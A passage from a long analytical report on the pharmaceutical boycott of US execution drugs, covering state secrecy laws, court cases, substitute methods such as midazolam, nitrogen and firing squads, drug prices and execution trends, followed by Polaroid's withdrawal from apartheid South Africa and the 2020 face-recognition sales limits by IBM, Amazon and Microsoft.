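Other pharmacists agreed to supply execution drugs and then regretted it. In 2013 Jasper Lovoi, who owned The Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy, sold Texas eight 2.5-gram doses of pentobarbital, enough for four executions at the usual 5 grams each. Lovoi said the state had promised him anonymity but let his name leak, which put him "in the middle of a firestorm" of protesters, hate calls and reporters. He asked for the drug back, but Texas refused, saying it had bought the vials legally, according to Fox News' *Texas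 refuses to give back lethal drugs, proceeds with execution*.

Missouri's first compounding pharmacy withdrew after it was publicly named and sued. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the state found another in time to execute Michael Taylor in February 2014 and kept its name secret. Ten years later, a supplier to Tennessee stopped communicating with the state's prison service after someone exposed its identity.

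Publicity could therefore scare off a small pharmacy even if no drug maker's contract bound it. A prison official's private promise had not protected Lovoi, so states needed to offer the next pharmacist stronger protection.

### What the secrecy laws cover

On the last day of its 2017 session, Indiana's legislature made the source of the state's execution drugs confidential, according to The Indiana Citizen's *One Heartbeat Away*. The law has several parts, each of which blocks a different way to identify the supplier.

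One part of the law protects the identity of anyone who contracts with the prison service to supply or compound a lethal substance. The state's wording, quoted in Marion Superior Court's *Order on Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), also covers information "reasonably calculated to lead to" that identity. The prison service can therefore withhold much more than a name. A batch number or delivery address could lead to the supplier, and Indiana argued that the price could too.

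The law also bars anyone from using the supplier's identity as evidence in a civil or criminal case, or from obtaining it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit makes the other hand over evidence. It exempts suppliers from oversight by the state's pharmacy and medical licensing boards, according to Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid for last round of execution* (2026). A pharmacist who ignores the profession's advice against supplying executions therefore has no reason to fear losing their licence for it.

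Georgia's 2013 law expressly covers manufacturers and anyone who supplies, compounds or prescribes the drugs. It classes their identities as a "confidential state secret" and shields them from both court orders and records requests. Tennessee's law prohibits public disclosure of any person or entity involved in obtaining lethal substances or carrying out executions. Because it concerns public disclosure, lawyers can argue about whether it also keeps evidence from the other side in a lawsuit.

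Secrecy laws harm a drug maker by making it harder to detect that a prison has its drug. If Nevada had had Indiana's law, its prison service could have refused the kind of records request that led Alvogen to its midazolam there. Alvogen could still have sued on suspicion, as Fresenius Kabi did in Nebraska, but it could not have used the lawsuit to find out which wholesaler had sold the drug, and so could not have cut that wholesaler off.

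Indiana may already have used a manufacturer's drug in this way. Before executing Roy Ward in October 2025, the prison service told a court that its pentobarbital came from a pharmaceutical manufacturer and had reached the state "without any post-manufacturing customizations". If so, the state obtained the drug despite any restrictions the manufacturer had, and the manufacturer may still not know that the drug was its own.

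States defend these laws as protection for suppliers. Missouri officials said they withheld their supplier's name because naming the supplier would expose it to protests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Missouri execution*. The hate calls Lovoi received show that this worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding everything about the drug, because a state can publish a potency result without naming the pharmacy. Lawyers for Jeffrey Weisheit, a prisoner in Indiana, pointed out that Arizona and South Carolina had disclosed information about their drug testing and asked Indiana to do the same (Smith, 2026, *Death row inmate's attorneys press for execution pause until Indiana provides drug*).

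### How courts have treated the laws

Prisoners have mostly failed to make states name their suppliers. In January 2014 Herbert Smulls asked Missouri to identify the compounding pharmacy that made the pentobarbital for his execution. The Eighth Circuit refused to order the disclosure, the US Supreme Court lifted a stay, and Missouri executed him, according to ABA Journal's *Inmate is executed amid 'cowardly shroud of secrecy' surrounding drug source*. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld its state's secrecy law a few months later.

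Under these rulings, a prisoner who wants to stop an execution because the drug is bad needs evidence, but the state may withhold the records that contain much of it. Arizona had benefited from the same problem in 2010 with its British thiopental.

Requests for other information have gone better. In June 2024 Niki Kelly, the editor of the Indiana Capital Chronicle, asked what the state had paid for pentobarbital and said she would accept an invoice with the supplier's name blacked out. The prison service refused more than three months later. After the newspaper sued, the service released a heavily redacted document that showed a figure of $900,000 without context. On February 27, 2026, Judge Clayton Graham ordered the state to disclose how much public money it had spent on the drug and awarded the newspaper its legal fees.

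In Tennessee, Chancellor Russell Perkins ruled in 2026 that the state had waived secrecy for a doctor, Mark Fowler, whom a prisoner's lawyers had already named. Perkins ordered the prison service to state whether Fowler would oversee the prisoner's execution, but postponed the deadline until a higher court reviewed the decision, News From The States reported.

Judges have sometimes read the secrecy laws narrowly, but in ways that help taxpayers and prisoners more than drug makers, because a manufacturer can do little with the price of a vial if it doesn't know who sold it.

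### The federal supply and Absolute Standards

The federal government executed 13 people with pentobarbital in 2020 and 2021, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). It obtained the drug much as Texas did. Reuters reported in July 2020 that the Justice Department had confirmed hiring a pharmacy to turn powdered pentobarbital into an injectable solution.

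Absolute Standards, of Hamden, Connecticut, is suspected of supplying the powder. The company, which had 21 employees in 2020, makes chemical samples that laboratories use to calibrate their instruments, and it is not registered with the FDA. In September 2018 it applied to the Drug Enforcement Administration to become a bulk manufacturer of pentobarbital. When Reuters asked about executions, the company's director, Stephen Arpie, said it did not know the final use of its products.

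In 2024 The Intercept cited two unnamed people who said that Arpie and the company's president, John Criscio, had told them the company made drugs for executions. That May, Criscio wrote to two Connecticut legislators that the company had stopped making and selling pentobarbital in December 2020 and did not intend to resume. He thereby confirmed that it had made the drug, but the claim that its powder was used in the federal executions, while plausible, depends mainly on anonymous sources.

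The methods that had worked on drug makers were hard to use against Absolute Standards. Like the small pharmacies, it had no pension funds among its shareholders, and it had no reputation with doctors to protect because it did not sell medicines to hospitals. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, wrote to the company in May 2021 to ask about its activities, but by then the executions were over.

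Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether any states bought from Absolute Standards. After South Carolina announced in September 2023 that it had obtained pentobarbital, The Intercept asked the state's prison service for its communications with the company. The prison service refused, partly because of the state's secrecy law.

### Christa Pike and the leftover vials

Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike on September 30, 2026. Last-minute legal disputes delayed the procedure by more than nine hours, and witnesses then watched and listened for two hours as she cried, whimpered and snored, according to *Why Tennessee's Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere* (Blakinger, 2026). Several minutes after the first dose of pentobarbital, Pike said her arm was burning. The executioners gave her a second dose, and she survived that too. Legal experts say no prisoner in the United States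 had previously survived even one dose of lethal injection drugs.

Pike spent days in hospital on a ventilator before returning to prison, where she said she was in constant pain. Tennessee's prisons commissioner, Frank Strada, announced his resignation, and Governor Bill Lee chose a former US attorney to carry out an independent review.

The cause was still unknown in mid-November. Pike's lawyers think the drug probably failed to enter her bloodstream properly and pooled in her arms, which were burned and blistered. That would suggest a problem with the needle rather than the drug. But the lawyers also want to know whether the pentobarbital had expired or was mixed, transported or stored improperly. Lee had already stopped Tennessee's executions for three years after learning that the prison service had not tested its drugs properly, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Tennessee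 Judge Orders Broader Media and Public Access to Executions*.

On October 7, Judge I'Ashea Myles ordered the state to preserve all the evidence, including log books, medical waste and officials' messages, according to NPR's *Judge orders that Christa Pike execution evidence be preserved* (2026). Her order also allowed Pike's lawyers to inspect, collect and test any leftover pentobarbital. On November 6 the state asked her to withdraw that permission, according to ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026).

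The state relied on a sworn statement from an unnamed prison employee. The employee said that anyone who handled the vials or saw their labels could identify the supplier, and that the supplier feared being identified even if parts of the labels were blacked out. The employee added that the supplier that broke off contact in 2024 did so after being exposed, and that Tennessee would probably not find a replacement if it lost the current one.

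Luke Ihnen, one of Pike's lawyers, replied that naming the supplier "has never been the goal" of the lawsuit. A court could perhaps have an independent laboratory test the residue without telling Pike's side where it came from. But the test would not resolve the questions about storage and expiry, which are why the lawyers want the labels.

The employee had an interest in making the danger sound serious. But if the statement is accurate, Tennessee's executions depend on one nervous supplier. The boycott has left the state with so few alternatives that, to avoid losing this supplier, it is trying to withhold evidence from a woman it failed to execute.

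### Thirty times the hospital price

A month after the attempt on Pike, Indiana bought pentobarbital to execute Weisheit, who had murdered two children. An inventory log shows that the prison service received six 50-millilitre vials on October 29. The state confirmed paying $275,000 but would not identify the seller. According to *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe* (Rahman, 2026), Weisheit's lawyers said they had identified the seller from a badly redacted invoice as Pharmaneek, a pharmacy facing suspension of its licence over alleged compounding violations.

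According to the lawyers, the state paid Pharmaneek a day after Indiana's pharmacy board ordered it to show why it should not shut down immediately. Inspectors had allegedly found unlabelled bottles, expired drugs on the shelves and gaps in the temperature logs. The lawyers asked for a reprieve, but Governor Mike Braun declined to intervene and the Indiana Supreme Court refused a stay by three votes to two. Indiana executed Weisheit early on November 5. The lawyers said the board had postponed Pharmaneek's hearing until December 14.

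The lawyers also said that a hospital would have paid $9,000 for the same drugs. By their figure, each vial would have cost a hospital $1,500, while Indiana paid about $45,800, roughly 30 times as much. The state has not confirmed the seller, but its own records show that it has paid such prices since 2024.

The table compares what states paid for 5 grams, the usual amount for one execution. Indiana's vials appear to hold 2.5 grams each, judging by a public defender's account of the state's protocol. The Idaho figure comes from Death Penalty News' *New document shows Indiana paid $900,000* (2025), and the Texas figure comes from Death Penalty Information Center's *New Documents Reveal Texas Has Spent More Than $775,000 on Lethal Injection*.

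| Purchase | Quantity | Total price | Price for 5 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2011 | One execution | $2,158 | $2,158 |
| Idaho, 2023 | 15 grams | $50,000 | About $16,700 |
| Indiana, February 2024 | 12 vials | $900,000 | $150,000 |
| Texas, September 2024 to February 2025 | 40 grams | More than $775,000 | About $97,000 |
| Indiana, April 2025 | 6 vials | $275,000 | About $91,700 |
| Indiana, by September 2025 | 2 vials | $100,000 | $100,000 |
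| Indiana, October 2026 | 6 vials | $275,000 | About $91,700 |

The Texas price is based on the assumption that the reported spending bought only the vials listed in the records. It is close to what Indiana has paid since 2025, so there may now be a going rate. Braun has given a higher figure for Indiana, $275,000 to $300,000 a dose, which may include the spare syringes that the protocol requires.

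The cost of making the drug can't explain such prices. Rite-Away charged Texas only two or three hundred dollars a bottle, and its pharmacist recalled prison employees telling him he could charge more. States are probably paying for a seller willing to risk exposure and deliver a small order by a particular date. Secrecy may also raise the price, because a state that hides its supplier can't openly invite others to offer a better price.

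The drugs don't seem to be of better quality for the price. Rite-Away had a long record of violations, and Pharmaneek, if it was the seller, was in trouble with its regulator. Two pharmacies are too few to prove a pattern, but a trade that respectable pharmacies avoid would probably attract those with less to lose.

States pay a similar premium for the people who work on executions. *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections* (Blau, 2026), which draws on records from a years-long court battle, reports that Georgia has paid more than $1.1 million since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic for at least one contractor to work on its lethal injections, and carried out one execution in that time. Oklahoma's fee for a doctor rose from $300 an execution to $15,000.

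Two of the three doses that Braun's predecessor bought for $900,000 expired before Indiana could use them, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun clarifies Indiana acquisition of execution drugs; reveals more than $1M spent*. Braun said he timed his own purchase to avoid being "stranded with it" if a court stopped the execution.

Indiana would not need to pay 30 times the hospital price for pentobarbital if ordinary wholesalers were willing to sell it for executions, so the premium is good evidence that the boycott has made the drug scarce for prisons while hospitals can still buy it cheaply. But Indiana has spent at least $1.55 million since 2024 and carried out four executions. A 2015 report for its legislature put the average cost of a death penalty trial at $385,458, so even $275,000 for the drugs is less than the state was already willing to spend to get the sentence.

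## Other drugs, other methods, and the effect on executions

States that could not find pentobarbital, or would not pay a secretive pharmacy's price, could change how they executed people. From 2013 they tried sedatives that no state had used in an execution before. Later, some replaced drugs with nitrogen gas or firing squads.

### Midazolam and the death of Clayton Lockett

Florida began using midazolam as the first of three drugs in October 2013, and other states soon copied it. Midazolam is a sedative in the same family as Valium. Hospitals use a lot of it, so it was easy to buy, but it is a poor substitute for a barbiturate. Many pharmacologists think it has a ceiling, a dose beyond which more of the drug does not make a person any less conscious. States paired it with a paralytic and potassium chloride, which brought back the danger that one-drug executions had removed.

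Oklahoma used midazolam on April 29, 2014, in the execution of Clayton Lockett, who had murdered Stephanie Neiman. The state would not say where it had got its drugs or why it had chosen them. Officials reportedly paid for them with petty cash, which left little record for a court or manufacturer to trace. The planned dose of midazolam was 100 milligrams, a fifth of Florida's. A paramedic and a doctor tried Lockett's arm, neck, chest and foot before the doctor got a needle into a vein in his groin. A cloth hid the spot from witnesses.

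The first injection began at 6:23 p.m. Ten minutes later, staff declared Lockett unconscious and started injecting the other two drugs. At 6:36 he began to struggle, raised his head and spoke. The doctor checked the needle and found that the vein had collapsed, so the drugs had soaked into the surrounding tissue, leaked out, or both. The prisons director called off the execution at 6:56, but Lockett died ten minutes later.

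Nobody knows how much midazolam reached Lockett's blood, so his death is weaker evidence against the drug than Joseph Wood's execution in Arizona that July. Executioners gave Wood fifteen doses of midazolam and the painkiller hydromorphone, and he gasped for much of the nearly two hours he took to die.

Oklahoma raised its dose to 500 milligrams and executed Charles Warner in January 2015. An autopsy report later showed that the state had used potassium acetate instead of the potassium chloride its protocol called for. The state executed nobody else until October 2021.

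Florida replaced midazolam in 2017 with the anaesthetic etomidate, over the objections of Janssen, which had developed it. Nebraska used the opioid fentanyl to execute Carey Dean Moore in 2018. Each new drug gave another company a reason to restrict its sales.

### What a prisoner has to prove

Prisoners who challenge a method of execution rely on the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In *Glossip v. Gross*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four on June 29, 2015 that such prisoners must prove both that the method carries a substantial risk of severe pain and that a known and available alternative would significantly reduce that risk. Richard Glossip and the other Oklahoma prisoners proved neither. The trial judge had believed the state's expert, who was virtually certain that 500 milligrams of midazolam would keep a prisoner from feeling pain,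 and the majority found no clear error in that.

The prisoners had named thiopental and pentobarbital as alternatives. Oklahoma answered that it had tried to buy them and failed, and the majority agreed that both were unavailable. The drug makers' refusal to sell had therefore left the prisoners without the available alternative their case required. Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the majority's reasoning would let a state burn a prisoner at the stake if it had nothing better available. Alito, who wrote the majority opinion, dismissed this as outlandish rhetoric.

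In a less extreme case in January 2019, federal magistrate judge Michael Merz found that Ohio's midazolam protocol would almost certainly cause Warren Henness severe pain. He still refused to stop the execution, because Henness had not shown that Ohio could get a better drug.

Prisoners can avoid this problem by proposing a method that needs no drug. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), the Supreme Court said that the state's own law need not allow the proposed method. It rejected a Missouri prisoner's proposal of nitrogen, partly because no state had ever used it. States have used firing squads, and drug companies can't block that method.

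### Nitrogen and the companies that sell it

Pure nitrogen kills by depriving the body of oxygen. According to Equal Justice Initiative's *Nitrogen Suffocation*, Oklahoma became the first state to allow its use in executions in 2015, after Lockett's death, followed by Mississippi in 2017 and Alabama in 2018.

In a brief to the US Supreme Court, the State of Alabama (2025) said it had adopted nitrogen after a dozen inmates demanded it as their alternative to lethal injection. The state had an interest in saying this, but the *Glossip* rule did push prisoners to propose other methods. Kenneth Smith named nitrogen while he was fighting a lethal injection. In November 2022, executioners failed to find a usable vein in his body. On January 25, 2024, Alabama made him the first person executed with nitrogen, which he was by then fighting too. The state had predicted that he would lose consciousness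 within seconds, but witnesses saw him shake and writhe for minutes.

Nitrogen is harder to boycott than a drug. It makes up 78 percent of the air, factories and laboratories buy it in cylinders, and anyone can buy a machine that separates it on site. Airgas, a large American supplier owned by the French company Air Liquide, has said since 2019 that it will not provide nitrogen for executions. Equal Justice Initiative's *Airgas Will Not Supply Nitrogen for Executions* reports that the company repeated this in January 2023. In the 2022 fiscal year, Alabama's state agencies spent more than $287,000 with Airgas, on supplies for forensic laboratories, transport and public health among other things. The prison service spent $1,634. Even if Airgas closed the prison service's account, another agency could give it a cylinder, much as a state hospital could supply it with a drug.

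Something like this may have happened in Louisiana, which executed Jessie Hoffman with nitrogen on March 18, 2025. Pictures of the execution chamber showed Airgas tanks with heavy tape partly covering the company's web address, according to a report in the New Orleans weekly Gambit that Hands Off Cain reproduced. Some of the tanks were green, a colour that often marks oxygen, so the pictures do not establish what was in them. Airgas, which had supplied the state for over 25 years, said it would raise any misuse it learned of directly with the state, but Louisiana's secrecy law makes misuse hard to discover.

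*Stop Corporations from Enabling Gas Executions*, by the campaign group Worth Rises, accuses Airgas of failing to enforce its own ban. Worth Rises had more success with FDR Safety, a workplace safety firm that withdrew from a contract with Alabama. Allegro Industries, which makes Alabama's gas mask, refused to take a position. A mask also gives its maker less control than a drug does, since a prison can presumably reuse the mask many times.

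Judges have done more than gas companies to obstruct nitrogen executions. On June 8, 2026, a federal appeals court held that a prisoner might stay aware for three minutes, which it called "intolerable" given the likely suffering. The next day, Judge Emily Marks permanently barred Alabama from using nitrogen on Jeffrey Lee (Chandler, 2026, *Judge bars Alabama nitrogen gas execution, says method is unconstitutionally cruel*). Lee had named the firing squad as his alternative, and Marks found that the state could switch to it.

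Alabama appealed the order, which protected only Lee and left the state free to execute him by injection or in the electric chair. In August Alabama executed another man by injection (Chandler, Loller and Stengle, 2026, *Alabama man put to death for the murder of a 5-year-old girl*). Alabama had turned to nitrogen partly because injection was difficult, but it was able to return to injection when nitrogen ran into legal trouble.

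### The return of firing squads

On March 7, 2025, South Carolina shot Brad Sigmon in the first American execution by firing squad since 2010. The state had pentobarbital by then, but Sigmon's lawyers said he chose the firing squad because the state would not tell him enough about the drug. Secrecy meant to preserve lethal injection thus helped lead a prisoner to reject it. The state shot two more prisoners that year. Robin Maher, who heads the Death Penalty Information Center, said an executioner missed in one of the first two executions, according to Dailyfly's *Advocates Raise Concerns Over ‘Violent’ Firing Squad Executions in Idaho* (2025).

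Idaho went further and made the firing squad its main method of execution from July 1, 2026. In 2023 the state had made it the backup for when officials could not get drugs, Boise State Public Radio (2025) reported. Legislators made it the main method after executioners failed to place a needle in a prisoner in February 2024. According to KIVI-TV, the head of the prison service has five days after a death warrant to certify that a firing squad is available, and the state uses injection only if one is not.

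Switching to the firing squad cost Idaho more than $1.2 million for a new execution chamber and about $4,800 for each rifle with its accessories, according to Police1's *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions*. That is far more than the state had paid for pentobarbital, but the chamber doesn't expire and no supplier can withhold it.

The federal government is moving the same way. On December 5, 2026, a firing squad of fourteen volunteer soldiers executed Nidal Hasan, who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Four of the soldiers fired live rounds (U.S. Army, *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had recommended the method (Slayton, *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad*, 2026). The government was not forced to use it, since other federal executions had used pentobarbital.

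### Executions since 2009

The yearly totals to 2025 come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The figure in the last row is the 153 executions that *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) counts from the start of 2022 to November 20, 2026, minus the 114 from 2022 through 2025.

| Year | Executions | By injection | By other methods |
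|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 51 | 1 electrocution |
| 2010 | 46 | 44 | 1 electrocution, 1 firing squad |
| 2011 | 43 | 43 | None |
| 2012 | 43 | 43 | None |
| 2013 | 39 | 38 | 1 electrocution |
| 2014 | 35 | 35 | None |
| 2015 | 28 | 28 | None |
| 2016 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 2017 | 23 | 23 | None |
| 2018 | 25 | 23 | 2 electrocutions |
| 2019 | 22 | 20 | 2 electrocutions |
| 2020 | 17 | 16 | 1 electrocution |
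| 2021 | 11 | 11 | None |
| 2022 | 18 | 18 | None |
| 2023 | 24 | 24 | None |
| 2024 | 25 | 22 | 3 nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | 39 | 5 nitrogen, 3 firing squad |
| 2026, to November 20 | 39 | All 12 up to mid-May | No nitrogen up to early June |

Hasan's execution brings the 2026 total to at least 40. Despite the new methods, more than four in five executions in 2025 were still by injection.

Executions fell by more than 60 percent between 2009 and 2016, the years in which the drug makers imposed their restrictions. The boycott may not be the reason, because executions were already falling before it. There were 98 in 1999, and well over half of the drop to 20 in 2016 had happened by 2009.

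Texas has rarely lacked drugs since it turned to compounded pentobarbital in 2013, but its executions still fell from 24 in 2009 to 7 in 2016. The boycott can explain little of that drop, which accounts for 17 of the national decline of 32 executions.

Courts also imposed fewer death sentences, down from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025. This decline cannot have directly held down executions in the early 2010s, because the people executed then had typically spent well over a decade on death row, and 2,024 people were still there even in October 2025. But whatever made juries and prosecutors less willing to seek or impose new death sentences probably also made officials less eager to carry out old ones.

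Politics drove the rise in executions in 2025. Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida’s Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025* points out that Florida's governor alone signs death warrants. The state went from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025, while executions in the rest of the country rose only from 24 to 28. Florida had carried out another 20 by November 19, 2026. Its drug supply evidently allowed far more executions than it had been carrying out, so the boycott had not kept the number low.

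### States that ran out of drugs

The boycott's effect is easier to see in single states, where officials had a prisoner to execute and nothing to inject.

| State | Period without executions | What ended it | Other reasons for the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | May 2011 to September 2024 | Pentobarbital, after a new secrecy law | Lawsuits over the electric chair and firing squad |
| Indiana | December 2009 to December 2024 | Pentobarbital | A lawsuit over its protocol |
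| Louisiana | January 2010 to March 2025 | Nitrogen | A federal lawsuit; a governor opposed to executions |
| Idaho | Since June 2012 | Nothing yet | A failed injection in 2024; building work |
| Ohio | Since July 2018 | Nothing yet | Doubts about midazolam; the governor's own views |

South Carolina is the clearest case. Its last drugs expired in 2013, and its law did not let it force a prisoner into the electric chair. Legislators changed that in 2021 and added the firing squad, but lawsuits blocked both methods until 2024. A 2023 secrecy law enabled the state to find a supplier of pentobarbital. South Carolina had gone a little over 13 years without an execution when it killed Freddie Owens by injection on September 20, 2024. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* incorrectly gives the gap as 15 years, ending in 2025.

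The state had carried out 43 executions between 1985 and 2011, or about 1.6 a year. At that rate it would have executed about 20 people during the gap, but that estimate is surely too high, because executions were falling elsewhere and only about half a dozen prisoners had run out of appeals when the drugs arrived. After the gap, the state executed seven people by the end of 2025. The boycott had delayed most of their deaths by some years. A delay may matter a great deal to a prisoner, who can use it to find new evidence or to go on living, but it is a smaller achievement than the length of the gap suggests.

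Louisiana's gap is harder to interpret. Hoffman's execution was the state's first in 15 years, according to *A Noxious Echo* (2026), but Louisiana had executed only one other person since 2002, a man who had given up his appeals. Governor John Bel Edwards, who opposed the death penalty, left office in January 2024, and his successor, Jeff Landry, signed the nitrogen law two months later. The drug shortage gave Edwards a reason not to act, but it stopped being an obstacle when Landry, who wanted executions, approved another method.

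Several long pauses in executions have nothing to do with drug makers. California last executed someone in 2006, well before Hospira's thiopental ran short. Court rulings on the state's procedure then halted executions, and Governor Gavin Newsom imposed a moratorium in 2019. In November 2026 he announced plans to commute more than 500 death sentences.

### Ohio's other medicines

Fear of losing medicines for patients stopped executions in Ohio. The state ran out of pentobarbital in 2013. In January 2014 it gave Dennis McGuire midazolam and hydromorphone instead, and he gasped and snorted and took about 25 minutes to die. Ohio executed nobody else until July 2017, when it had obtained more midazolam. It passed a law to shield compounding pharmacies from publicity but could not find one willing to help. Its most recent execution was in July 2018.

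Mike DeWine became governor in January 2019, the same month Merz ruled in Warren Henness's case. DeWine postponed Henness's execution and told the prison service to look at other drugs. That summer he said that if a company found Ohio had used its drug in an execution, it might stop selling the state any of its products. Ohio bought medicines for prisoners and for patients in its psychiatric hospitals, and DeWine feared that thousands of people who got drugs through state programmes could lose them. In September 2019 a federal appeals court rejected Merz's reasoning about pain, but DeWine kept postponing executions because of the drug makers.

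No drug maker seems to have carried out such a threat against a state. Arkansas used Pfizer's vecuronium on four prisoners in 2017, and there is no sign that the state's public hospitals lost Pfizer's medicines. A company that objects to harming people with its products would look bad if it withheld them from the sick. But DeWine did not need to think the threat was likely to be carried out, because even a small risk to so many patients could outweigh a few executions.

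This was the strongest leverage any company had over a state during the boycott. Missouri's prison service could ignore Fresenius Kabi's punishment of a wholesaler, but DeWine was responsible for both the prisons and the patients, so he had to weigh one against the other.

DeWine may also have wanted a reason to stop. He had helped to write Ohio's death penalty law as a state senator in 1981, but in 2020 he said he had become much more sceptical about whether it deterred crime. That December he called lethal injection a practical impossibility and said legislators would have to choose another method before executions could resume. A bill to allow execution by nitrogen failed to pass in 2024, and in May 2026 the Death Penalty Information Center still listed Ohio among the states with a moratorium. Other governors faced the same companies and went ahead with executions, so the threat probably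 worked in Ohio because DeWine already had doubts.

### What the counts leave out

No table lists the executions that officials never scheduled. A prosecutor who knows that the prison has no drugs may not bother to ask for an execution date. A judge may also halt an execution for reasons unrelated to supply. Officials can blame a shortage for a delay they want anyway, and secrecy laws make it hard to check what drugs a prison has.

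Some of the boycott's effects were indirect. Arizona stopped executions for almost eight years after Wood's death, and Oklahoma for more than six after Warner's. Neither state would have been using midazolam if barbiturates had been easy to buy, so one could reasonably attribute those pauses to the boycott. One could equally blame careless officials, since other states used midazolam without halting executions. The boycott probably prevented or delayed several dozen executions, mostly in states that carried out few to begin with, but that is a guess from a handful of cases.

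### Did the boycott make executions worse?

There is much truth in Alito's complaint that the boycott left states with worse drugs. Wood would almost certainly have died faster from pentobarbital, and the companies knew by 2014 that states were replacing barbiturates with midazolam.

But lethal injections were going wrong before any company restricted its drugs. The political scientist Austin Sarat found that executioners had botched about 7 percent of them up to 2010, a higher share than for any other American method. Executions with pentobarbital still go wrong, as the attempt on Christa Pike did. Better drugs do not help when the needle is in the wrong place. When Texas executed Reinaldo Dennes on November 19, 2026, officials struggled to find a vein. His spiritual adviser, Jeff Hood, told Miller and Mesa that Dennes had heaved, thrashed and begged them to kill him.

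Defenders of the boycott add that states chose their substitutes. Oklahoma did not have to use a fifth of Florida's dose or cover the needle with a cloth, and it could have waited, as Ohio did. Oklahoma was therefore to blame for Lockett's death, but that does not entirely excuse the companies and campaigners. A company that withdraws one drug can foresee that some states will switch to another, and it shares some responsibility for the consequences it can foresee. But the alternative was to keep supplying drugs for executions, and no drug maker could be expected to do that to keep executions painless.

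Another objection is that the boycotts endanger hospitals' drug supply, and the evidence for this is mixed. American patients lost access to thiopental, and some hospitals went months without Fresenius Kabi's propofol. Both cases arose when someone demanded, or tried to enforce, complete control over where a drug went. The later schemes, such as Pfizer's, let hospitals order as before and do not appear to have caused shortages.

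Prisons can also take medicine from patients. In April 2020, when hospitals were running short of sedatives and paralytics for people on ventilators, a group of doctors, pharmacists and public health experts asked states to hand over their execution stocks. The amounts were small, but they included midazolam and fentanyl that makers had sold for that kind of care.

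## Other companies that refused governments: cameras, face recognition, satellites and cloud services

Other companies have also tried to restrict how governments use their products, and some could switch the product off. Polaroid could not, because it sold a physical product, as drug makers do. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft offered face-recognition software, while SpaceX and Microsoft ran services that customers could reach only through the company's equipment.

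### Polaroid and the South African passbook

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, black people had to carry a passbook, a photo identity document that officials used to control where they could live and work. In September 1970 two Polaroid employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, noticed a mock-up of an identity card for South Africa's mines department on an office notice board. As Ramirez recounts in *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*, they had not known Polaroid did business in South Africa. When Williams first approached managers, they said they did not know either.

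*Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971) quotes a Polaroid memo of October 6, 1970, which said there was no sign that the South African government was using the company's ID-2 identification system for apartheid. The memo also said that Polaroid's distributor had sold the system to the country's army and air force. After more than 200 people, mostly Polaroid employees, protested, the company stopped selling any product, including film, that might be used for passbooks.

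In January 1971 Polaroid extended the ban to all sales to the South African government, including the military and police, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. It kept selling to private customers through its independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and promised better pay and training for the distributor's black workers. Polaroid fired Hunter and Williams, who had called for a boycott until the company left South Africa.

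Frank & Hirsch secretly kept supplying the government. It sent the bills through a drugstore in Johannesburg and delivered the film directly to government agencies in unmarked cartons, the anti-apartheid magazine Southern Africa reported in 1978. Indres Naidoo, who worked for the distributor, got a copy of a delivery note to the United States in October 1975. The note listed film for the office in Pretoria that administered the passbooks.

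The story became public only in November 1977, when Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe reported it. Polaroid sent investigators to South Africa, and after they confirmed the scheme, the company cut its ties with the country on November 21. Managers denied having known about the sales, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. The denial is plausible, since the distributor had taken steps to deceive them, but they had known that something like this could happen. At a congressional hearing in 1971, Polaroid vice president Thomas Wyman conceded that buyers could get the film indirectly even if the company stopped selling it to the government (Jelonnek, 2019, *Polaroid in Südafrika*).

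Polaroid could cut off Frank & Hirsch once it knew, but it had little power over the passbooks. In 1971, a group of Polaroid employees who defended the company said that its film accounted for 10 percent of passbook photographs and that none came from the ID-2 system. Hunter replied that all passbooks used instant film, and Ramirez also describes a Polaroid photo as central to the passbook. Jelonnek could not find any passbooks in the ID-2 format, which supports the employees' claim about that system but doesn't show how much ordinary Polaroid film the government used.

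If the 10 percent figure is right, the government already took 90 percent of its photographs without Polaroid. It might still have been able to buy Polaroid film, because the company did not tell its distributors in other countries to stop selling to South Africa. The withdrawal mattered more as a political event. GBH calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave South Africa for political reasons, and the company gave up less than $5 million a year in sales by leaving.

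### Face recognition without IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies limited its sale within four days of one another. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

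Amazon ran Rekognition on its own computers, so it could refuse a police force by closing its account. But Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, told the television series Frontline in early 2020 that he did not think the company knew how many police departments were using face recognition. Customers could combine Rekognition with dozens of other Amazon services in their own software, and if the account was in a contractor's name, Amazon might not be able to tell that the faces belonged to police suspects.

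Police forces had little trouble doing without the three companies, because most had never depended on them. Microsoft said it had not sold face recognition to American police departments, and specialist vendors such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France already supplied many forces. The false match that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 came from smaller vendors' software.

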